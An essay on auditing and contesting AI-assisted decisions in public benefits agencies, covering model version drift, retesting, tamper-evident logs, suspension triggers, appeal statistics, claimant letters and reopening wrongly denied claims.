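An audit result can go out of date even if the agency changes nothing. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models from five providers decide whether to invest in a start-up, varying only the founder's name and university. He repeated the test over 13 months, and every model favoured founders from elite universities in every round. But within a year, providers had retired two of the four models tested in September 2025 and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini used.

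The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name, but its pattern of bias had changed, and its preference for elite founders was about a fifth smaller. That preference barely changed in another test five weeks later, so the drop was probably not random variation. DeepSeek's old model had given elite founders much larger sums, while its new one funded them much more often. An auditor who looked only at the sums would have thought the bias had shrunk.

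The provider of a rented model may change it without notice, which is a problem for benefits agencies deciding claims as well as for start-up investors. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, but gave less than they had promised in both cases that Facchini could check. An agency can avoid unannounced changes by running an open model on its own computers, as Colorado did, though it may have to accept a weaker model.

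The agency should repeat its tests whenever the provider changes the model, somebody edits the prompt, or officials change the policy text that the model uses. After a policy change, it must first update the expected answers in the test set. It should also run the same few dozen files through the system every week, in case the provider has changed something without announcing it.

An agency can retest a model that recommends outcomes without marking every file again. Suppose the old and new versions each make recommendations on 1,000 files and agree on 930. On those 930, both are right or both are wrong, so any difference in accuracy must come from the other 70. Staff read only those 70 and find that the new version is right in 50 and the old one in 20, an improvement of three percentage points. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) describes a formal check of this kind for model updates. The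 check leaves a record that lets an outsider recompute the verdict, and it limits the risk of error across a whole series of updates. Without such a limit, an agency that repeats an imperfect test at every update will eventually let a worse model through.

The shortcut can't reveal mistakes that both versions make, so the agency still needs its random sample. It also doesn't work directly on summaries, since two versions will almost never use the same words. For summaries, staff can compare which of the listed facts each version included.

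An improved average can also hide new errors. The 20 files that the new version gets wrong might all concern people who quit their jobs because of illness. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, 2026) proposes separate tests for each kind of risk and a checkpoint that blocks any update that fails one. In exploratory trials on several model versions, targeted tests revealed deterioration that did not show in overall scores.

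According to Ho and colleagues, federal guidance on buying AI encourages agencies to make vendors restore the previous version of a system when a new one performs badly. A vendor can do this only if it still has the previous version, so the contract should also require the vendor to keep that version available until the new one has passed its audit.

### What the log must keep

To find out why Dana Whitlock's email was missing from her summary, an auditor needs these records from the day the model wrote it:

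- the input, meaning every document in the file as it then stood
- the exact model version and its settings
- the full prompt
- any passages that the software retrieved from manuals or the file
- the output, word for word
- the adjudicator's edits
- the final decision, with its date and the name of the adjudicator

If the email was in the input but not in the summary, the model left it out. If it was not in the input, the fault lies in the scanning or the search. If it was in the summary, the adjudicator overlooked or discounted it.

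In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) also propose recording who approved each version, who waived a test and why, and what the agency did after each incident. They point out that investigators otherwise have to piece this together from emails and old tickets.

The system's log should make tampering detectable. For each entry, the software calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. Each calculation also includes the previous entry's hash, so if someone later edits an entry, the hashes from that point on no longer match unless that person recalculates them all. An agency that controls the whole log could do that, so it should regularly send the latest hash to an outside body such as the state auditor.

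A complete log is also a second copy of people's medical and financial records. Ojewale and colleagues suggest keeping hashes and redacted summaries in the main log, with pointers to the full texts in a more restricted store. The agency must then keep those texts for as long as a challenge is possible, because nobody can reconstruct Dana's email from its hash.

### Auditing what was left out

An ordinary source log lists what the model used. Niu proposes that auditors also be able to see what the software rejected, which he calls "negative provenance". With each important output, the software would save a list of the texts the model received, the search results left out, and the passages cut for length. Each exclusion would have a standard code, such as "redundant" or "too old". For welfare claims, the list would cover the data sources and personal details that went into the case record.

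Suppose Dana's file contains 60 documents and the model receives only the 12 that the search ranks highest. Her email quotes an earlier message, so the software excludes it as redundant. An auditor who examines the document lists for 2,000 files finds that the software excluded claimants' emails as redundant in 300 files and employers' letters in 40. Claimants may send more duplicates, so the auditor opens some of the excluded emails to check. The auditor could not have noticed the pattern by reading Dana's summary.

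A search can fail to find a document that the model needs. In a claim file, this is easy to fix, because the software can list every document the model never received. That list would not have helped Karim, because the model received his whole transcript and left the burn out of what it wrote. As models become able to read entire files at once, more omissions will be of this kind, and auditors will have to find them by comparing summaries with files.

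### What a public register reveals

Some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines the register of an unnamed Dutch city, concentrating on Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare. Avola applies fixed legal rules and is not a language model. Eight people from the city government, a municipal ombudsman and civil society groups took part in interviews or workshops, and most helped map how the city supervises the tool.

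The register listed the city's assessments of Avola's effects on privacy and fundamental rights, but not their findings. The researchers obtained the fundamental rights assessment. The city had not tracked Avola's errors, and its answer to the question about error measures was that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them.

Complaints went to the caseworker responsible for the case, so de Troya and colleagues think it possible that nobody ever adds them up. The city also sent incident reports to the vendor, but participants couldn't tell whether these described wrong decisions or were just technical logs. If 40 people complained about the same faulty rule, each complaint might be kept in a separate file without anyone asking the vendor to correct the rule.

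The study is small and did not establish that this had happened. But an agency can easily prevent it by coding every complaint and error report by tool and type of problem, and having one person review the totals each month. One of the ombudsman's staff thought the existing register gave only "the illusion of explanatory power". The register should then list error rates, sample sizes, the date and model version of the last test, and the number of complaints.

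### Who should do the auditing

| Auditor | Access | Independence | Recent example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal quality team | Every file and log | Weak, since it answers to the managers who chose the tool | Home Office specialists' checks of live summaries, 2026 |
| Auditor-general or legislative auditor | Can usually demand records | Strong | New York City Comptroller's audit of MyCity, 2025 |
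| Ombudsman | Can investigate complaints and request files | Strong, but usually can only recommend | Dutch municipal ombudsman's staff in the register study, 2026 |
| Outside researchers | Public tools, or whatever the agency agrees to share | Strong if they can publish freely | Ho and colleagues' test of state chatbots, 2025 |

Only an internal team can check hundreds of files every month, but its managers may not want to hear the results. An outsider should therefore recheck part of the team's sample, much as GAO checked the IRS's test calls.

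Legislative auditors can obtain records that an agency would rather keep private, but their audits are infrequent and often late. Wisconsin's auditors found the high error rates in the state's claims model while reviewing a financial year that had already ended. The agency refused their request for regular testing, which it seemed to take as a demand to retrain the model. The tests would only have shown whether retraining was necessary.

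The Dutch city has to cooperate with its ombudsman, but it could not have handed over error figures that nobody had collected. The ombudsman's staff also said their work was more about people than systems. They are well placed to notice repeated complaints of the same kind, and could then ask an auditor with technical staff to investigate. In the Robodebt case, officials misled the Ombudsman about the legal advice, so an investigator should ask for the original documents and logs instead of relying on an agency's description of them.

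Outside researchers can audit a public tool without anyone's permission. Ho and colleagues found unemployment chatbots in 25 states and asked each the same three questions. Fourteen gave useful help on how to file a claim, eight on which documents to bring, and six on whether someone who quits for health reasons can qualify. New York's chatbot, which had won an award, answered none of the three.

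Five of the chatbots used generative AI and did better, so the researchers gave them 11 harder questions. Indiana's and Mississippi's each got ten right, and South Dakota's got three. Florida's stated the earnings rule correctly but then treated $7,000 as less than the required $4,500. Eleven questions are too few to measure accuracy, and even ten correct answers are compatible with a true accuracy rate as low as 59%. But one clear mistake is enough to show that a chatbot needs fixing. Outside researchers can't see how many claimants got the same answer, but the agency could find this in its logs.

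### When to suspend the system

The agency should decide before launch what would make it stop using the model. These would be reasonable triggers:

- The failure rate is clearly above the rate for staff. If staff summaries fail 5% of the time, 27 failures in 300 are enough, because the whole plausible range is above 5%. Three failures in 30 are not, and the agency should check a few hundred more that week.
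- The rate is clearly too high for one language or group. The agency can then suspend the model for that group alone.
- The same serious mistake appears in several files. The agency should stop using the model for that kind of case and search the log for others.
- The model, prompt or policy text has changed and the new version has not passed its tests.
- The log is incomplete, or the agency has refused an auditor access to it.

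Suspending the model also has drawbacks, since claimants may wait longer and staff make mistakes too. If staff summaries failed 15% of the time, withdrawing a model that failed 9% of the time would leave claimants worse off. The first trigger therefore depends on the staff failure rate, not on a fixed number.

Someone other than the people responsible for delivering the project should make the decision. Niu suggests an independent safety office with the power to block a release, and would judge its independence by whether it has ever delayed or stopped one. The office could also order a suspension.

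The agency must also be able to process claims without the model. If it has cut the adjudicators whose hours the model was supposed to save, suspending the model will stop payments to people who did nothing wrong, and managers will be under pressure to ignore the triggers for suspension. The agency should keep enough trained staff to cover several weeks, and have them handle some claims without the model every month to stay in practice.

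## Letting people contest and correct a decision

An audit may show that a model drops evidence from 9% of files even if no one opens Dana Whitlock's file. Dana would notice at once that her email was missing, but only if she saw what the adjudicator had read. She would also have to think a challenge was worth the trouble, and most people who lose a claim never challenge the decision.

### How few people appeal

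Personal Independence Payment (PIP) is Britain's main disability benefit for people of working age. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) reconsiders disputed decisions before they can go to a tribunal. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to April 2026* (2026) covers 3.6 million initial decisions from 2021 to 2025. For every 1,000 of them:

| What happened | Number |
|---|---|
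| DWP made no award | 460 |
| The claimant asked for a reconsideration | about 200 |
| The claimant appealed | about 70 |
| DWP changed the decision before the hearing | about 13 |
| The tribunal overturned the decision | about 30 |

No more than 15% of the people DWP refused went on to appeal. The true share may be lower, because the 70 people who appealed may include some who received an award but thought it was too low. Claimants whose appeals reached a hearing won 65% of the time.

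People who didn't appeal would probably have won less often than those who did, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But their cases can't all have been hopeless. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), by the British law reform charity JUSTICE, reports that the Department for Work and Pensions left 780,000 Personal Independence Payment awards unchanged after reconsideration between 2013 and 2020, and that 420,000 of those claimants did not appeal. If only one in ten of them had a good case, 42,000 people missed out.

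Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues interviewed people seeking land deeds near Chennai, India, and housing assistance near Boston, United States, for *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (2024). They also interviewed the lawyers, charity workers and officials who dealt with these people. Neither place used algorithms for these decisions. The researchers wanted to know what challenging a decision is like for poor and marginalised people before software makes it harder.

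A housing applicant near Boston, an immigrant from El Salvador, won an appeal because a case manager guided her through it. She still didn't understand why the housing authority had refused her, and she wouldn't appeal again because "I don't wanna bother anybody". Other applicants missed letters that they generally had ten days to answer. One woman had checked on her application for about a decade when she found that the authority had removed her name. Near Chennai, villagers feared retaliation from local officials. Charity workers there had officials sign and date copies of applications so that nobody could later deny receiving them.

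Lawyers also knew which facts mattered. A tenant facing the loss of her housing might only apologise and promise it won't happen again. Her lawyer would explain that she was in treatment for anxiety and depression and that her doctor was changing her medication, which gives the authority a reason to let her stay. The study is small, and the researchers found many of their applicants through lawyers and charities, so people who had no help may fare worse.

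### Access to the evidence

Dana first needs to know that the agency used a model, and for what. A letter can tell her in one sentence: "An AI program summarised your file, and an official decided your claim." Without that sentence, she has no reason to ask for the summary. A general notice such as "AI may assist our staff" is too vague to help her. The agency can leave out uses that couldn't affect the result, such as correcting an official's spelling.

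She then needs to see the summary beside the documents it came from. Stewart argues that an explanation is of little use to someone who can't check it, and he collected his 168 legal cases to see how much access to evidence matters. He searched two legal databases, published enforcement actions, academic surveys, journalism and campaigners' case lists for the years 2012 to 2025. He kept disputes in which an algorithm played a material part in a harmful decision and somebody formally challenged it.

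Stewart coded every case himself. When he recoded 50 of them two weeks later, he reached the same answer about access to evidence in 47, but another researcher might still have disagreed with him. Full access meant the challengers obtained the system's inputs and outputs, plus either its logic or comparable cases. Partial access meant they had only outputs or could see a pattern. He counted a case as successful if it led to a favourable judgment, a court order, a formal finding by a regulator or a settlement of at least $50,000.

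| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Unresolved | Success rate in resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Challengers with any access won 93% of resolved cases, though some totals differ slightly elsewhere in the paper. All six challenges that failed with full access were against online platforms, which American law shields from much liability for what their users post. In the government benefits category, challengers won all 20 resolved cases in which they had access. They also won one of the three in which they had no access, when California reversed mass lockouts from unemployment accounts after a public outcry.

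This pattern doesn't show that access causes success, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and challengers may drop a case once the evidence turns out to be weak. A judge may also be more willing to order disclosure when the claim already looks strong. The coding also made a well-prepared case more likely to count as one with access, because in borderline cases Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and no access if their claim was general. Also, only 11 of the cases without access had ended.

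So the better argument for giving Dana her file is still that she can't answer evidence she hasn't seen. Nobody can conclude that having the file would make her ten times as likely to win.

The cost of giving claimants their summaries depends on how the agency does it. Stewart cites figures of €15 to €50 for answering a request for personal data under European law. If 20,000 of an agency's 100,000 claimants asked for their summaries, answering them at €50 each would cost €1 million. Software that attaches the summary and a list of documents to every notice should cost much less, although staff must still remove other people's private details.

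Stewart would go further and let people test the system. Dana could change one thing in her file and rerun the model, up to 50 times, to see whether the output changed. If the agency no longer had the version of the model it used on her claim, the law would presume in her favour. That presumption is a good idea because it gives agencies a reason to keep old versions. The testing suits numerical scores better than summaries, which vary from one run to the next. Few claimants would know what to try, but their advisers might. Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026), in *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, worked with social counsellors to design an interface for understanding and contesting a system that detects welfare fraud.

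### A letter Dana can answer

This invented letter is legally recognisable but almost impossible to challenge:

> Dear Claimant,
>
> The agency has denied your claim. We reviewed all available information and found that you did not take reasonable steps to keep your job. You may have the right to appeal within the applicable period.

Here is the same decision in a form that Dana can contest:

> Dear Ms Whitlock,
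>
> I have denied your claim for unemployment benefits from 4 May. You told us that you quit because the care home left one person alone on night shifts. That can be a good reason, but the law expects people to warn their employer first if they can. I found no evidence that you did, and the care home says you gave no reason.
>
> An AI program wrote a summary of your file, and I used it when I made this decision. I enclose the summary and a list of the 14 documents in your file. Please check whether the summary leaves anything out.
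>
> An email, a text message or a statement from a colleague could change the decision. So could your own account of a conversation with your manager, or of why a warning would have been useless.
>
> To challenge the decision, call us, write to us or tick the first box below by 15 July. You only need to say that you disagree. An official who has not worked on your claim will start from your documents, not from the summary. Keep filing your weekly claims, because if you win we can pay only for the weeks you claimed.
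>
> If you would like a free adviser to call you, tick the second box.
>
> M. Ortega, adjudicator

Dana finds her email on the list as document 9 but can't find it in the summary. She writes "Document 9 is my email to the manager" and sends the form back.

The third paragraph of the letter and the second box follow Karusala and colleagues' suggestions that agencies list common defences and offer to put people in touch with an advocate. Listing defences gives people the same coaching they would get from a lawyer. Some officials will object that it coaches people to invent a conversation, but the agency can still ask the manager whether the conversation took place. The letter will lead to more challenges, and the agency should budget for them.

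### Correcting the summary before the decision

It would have been better to send Dana the summary before Ortega decided. DWP's experience suggests that asking people for evidence can change many decisions. In 2019 its staff began contacting claimants, where appropriate, to collect more evidence during reconsiderations. The share of reconsiderations that changed an award rose from 23% that January to 39% in December. Other changes may have contributed, and by early 2026 the share had fallen to 26%.

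An early check costs money on every claim, including those the adjudicator would have decided correctly anyway. *The cost of not getting Personal Independent Payment decisions right the first time* (2024) estimates that the decisions tribunals overturned in 2019/20 cost DWP £23–29 million in administration. There were 59,400 of them, so each cost about £390 to £490. If sending a claimant her summary and dealing with any reply costs £10, checking 1,000 claims costs £10,000. DWP would recover that by preventing about 20 to 26 decisions that tribunals would otherwise overturn. Tribunals overturned about 76 per 1,000 claims that year, so the check would have to prevent about a quarter to a third of them.

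That is a lot to expect, and the check might not save DWP enough to cover its cost. But the estimate leaves out what the tribunals spent and how the wait affected claimants. An agency could start by checking the claims it is about to refuse, where a mistake does the most harm.

Many claimants won't reply to a letter asking for their side. A housing authority near Boston sent letters before some denials so that applicants could explain a criminal record, but few answered, and staff wondered whether the letters had arrived. Agencies should also phone or text claimants, and let them name an adviser who receives copies. If a claimant still doesn't respond, the adjudicator should read the original documents more carefully, because nobody else has checked the model's summary.

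### Keeping the payment going

A challenge can take longer than people are able to wait. British social security appeals took 35 weeks on average in early 2026, up from 18 in early 2013, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs* (2026). The wait may grow, as the number of new appeals rose by 55% in a year and the number of open cases by 63% (*Tribunal statistics quarterly April to June 2026*, 2026).

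Suppose an agency stops paying 1,000 people £100 a week, and all of them appeal and wait 35 weeks, so each goes without £3,500. In the latest figures, tribunals ruled for the claimant in 60% of the cases they heard. At that rate, 600 people are eventually due £2.1 million, which may arrive after they have lost their homes. If the agency keeps paying everyone until their appeals are decided, those 600 get their money on time, but the agency also pays £1.4 million to the 400 who lose. With the 18-week wait of 2013, it would pay those 400 people £720,000, so a government can cut the cost by deciding appeals faster.

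Paying people while they appeal will attract some weak appeals, and those who lose may face a debt. In American food assistance, a household that appeals in time can usually keep its benefits until the hearing but must repay them if it loses, which may deter people with good cases. The agency could write off the debt unless the claimant was dishonest.

American law similarly lets credit-card customers withhold payment of a disputed charge while the bank investigates. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, examine that law as one possible model for challenging automated decisions. Dana, however, is a new applicant with no existing payment to continue, so she would need a quick decision or an emergency payment.

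### A reviewer who starts from the file

If the official who reviews Dana's denial opens the summary first, she may miss the email too. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), which analyses responses to an Australian consultation on AI, found that most respondents wanted the same process for AI decisions as for human ones, with an emphasis on human review. But the reviewer also has to form her view from the claimant's challenge and the original documents before looking at the summary or the first decision. If the summary was wrong, she can record how.

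Reviewing 20,000 files a year at an hour each would occupy about 12 full-time staff. Much shorter reviews would defeat their purpose. DWP's reconsiderations of initial PIP decisions change the award in 16% of cases, while tribunals overturn 65% of the cases they hear. The gap could mean that DWP's reviewers defer to the first decision, but tribunals also see a selected group of cases, often with new evidence, and can question the claimant in person. The gap is large enough that DWP should test for deference, for example by hiding the first decision from some reviewers.

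### Should a model help with the appeal?

A model could help many people write an appeal. It can translate the letter and prompt Dana to say whether she told anyone about the staffing. It might also flag that a tenant's account of her illness supports a request for reasonable accommodation under American law, even though she has never heard the term. A lawyer near Boston told Karusala and colleagues that people with good legal arguments often don't know how to frame them. Legal advice is scarce, and someone who hates bothering officials may be willing to use a chatbot.

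The model may also make things worse. It can cite a case that doesn't exist or turn "I think I told her in March" into a definite statement, which damages Dana's credibility when the care home produces its records. Long AI-written appeals would also slow reviewers down, as long complaints already do. The agency that refused her claim should not run the tool, because it would learn the weak points of her case and has an interest in her giving up. A legal aid organisation could run it with public money, quote the claimant's own words in the appeal, and have a person available for difficult cases. That seems better than leaving people to write alone or use whatever chatbot they find.

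Letting a model handle the first stage of an appeal is riskier, but it could be faster. The agency denied Dana's claim for lack of evidence that it already has in document 9, and a program could find that mismatch the same day. Some people would get their money months earlier.

A refusal from the model could become one more point at which people give up. DWP's reconsiderations are done by officials, and more than half of the claimants in JUSTICE's figures still went no further, so people drop out at an extra stage whoever runs it. A second run of the same model may also overlook the same document. The agency could avoid both problems by allowing the program only to recommend decisions in the claimant's favour, which an official then confirms. Every other case would go straight to the human reviewer, without the claimant having to do anything and without the reviewer learning that the program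 had found nothing in the claimant's favour.

### Contesting the rule

Kaminski and Urban argue that people should have a right, modelled on due process, to contest AI decisions about them, in addition to rules that govern the whole system. Dana would use that right to argue that the chatbot's wrong answer excused her late claim. If she wins, the agency pays her for the five weeks, but the prompt may keep its narrow definition of good cause, in which case the next person the chatbot misleads will lose. Australia's benefits agency responded to tribunal rulings against Robodebt in much the same way.

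Contesting the rule means arguing that the prompt's definition is narrower than the law. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes group rights to contest AI systems. These would suit such a challenge better than an individual appeal, because an advice charity that has seen 30 such cases is better placed to make the argument than Dana.

Karusala and colleagues describe officials near Chennai who would not issue widow's cards, which give access to benefits, without a death certificate. Women whose husbands had disappeared couldn't produce one, and officials repeatedly refused them when they applied individually. When the women went as a group, the press took notice and the district's senior official issued the cards immediately. It isn't clear whether the rule changed for women who came later.

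People affected by a system may want to challenge more than its rules. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 people about a risk-scoring system that Amsterdam had designed to detect illegal holiday lets but had not put into use. The interviewees wanted support from officials and from other people flagged by the system, and they wanted to know who was responsible for it. The paper also cites earlier work in which people objected to a system's purpose, or to automation itself. An appeal officer can't settle such objections, so they belong in a public consultation before the agency adopts the system.

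An agency can easily use individual appeals to find systemic errors. When a reviewer upholds an appeal, she should record whether the cause could affect other people. If it could, a named policy official would have to fix it or publish reasons for not doing so. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* argues that a single challenge can reveal a systemic error and save the government money later.

### Reopening cases nobody appealed

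Once Dana wins, the agency has to look for other people with the same problem, and it should start with the cause. If the log shows that the software excluded her email as a duplicate, staff can search for every denied claim in which it did the same, much as Australia identified the Robodebt debts.

If the model received the email but didn't mention it, the agency can't find similar cases by searching the log. It can still narrow the search by checking the reason for each denial. An omission matters most where the official refused the claim for lack of evidence even though the evidence was in the file.

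Suppose a model has summarised 100,000 files, and officials denied 12,000 of the claims for lack of evidence. Unknown to the agency, 600 of those 12,000 summaries left out something that could have changed the result. The agency gives a different model each original file, its summary and the stated reason for denial, and asks it to find any passage that bears on that reason but is missing from the summary. The second model flags 1,500 files, 480 of which have real omissions, and staff read those 1,500 instead of all 12,000.

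The second model has missed 120 people among the 10,500 files it didn't flag. Staff read a random 500 of those files and find six omissions, which suggests about 126 in total, though the true number could plausibly be from about 50 to 270. At an hour a file, the whole exercise takes 2,000 hours instead of 12,000. The agency can then either read the remaining 10,000 files or send those claimants their summaries and ask what is missing. It shouldn't stop there, because dozens of people have probably lost money they were owed.

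When staff find that evidence was omitted, the agency should reopen the claim without waiting for the claimant to ask. If it invites people to apply, it will mostly hear from those who were already likely to appeal, and the others will miss out again. An official should review the claim with the missing evidence and pay any arrears. If she needs more information, she should call the claimant, and if nobody answers, she should keep the case open and try again. The decision letter should explain what went wrong and restart the time limit for an appeal, in case the new decision is also wrong. The agency should not use these reviews to take benefits away from people who did nothing dishonest, or claimants will be afraid to report errors.

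Agencies also need the legal power to correct decisions. British benefits regulations let the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) revise a decision at any time because of an official error. However, an error doesn't count as official if someone outside the department helped cause it, and a vendor might count as an outsider. The government should settle that question before DWP relies on a vendor's model, because otherwise thousands of people could be left waiting for repayment while it is resolved.

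Open Rights Group has asked the Home Office to take measures for asylum applicants whom its AI tools have already affected. The department would have to compare summaries with transcripts to find them, starting with refusals. It would also have to act quickly for someone like Karim, because a corrected decision is of little use after he has been sent back.
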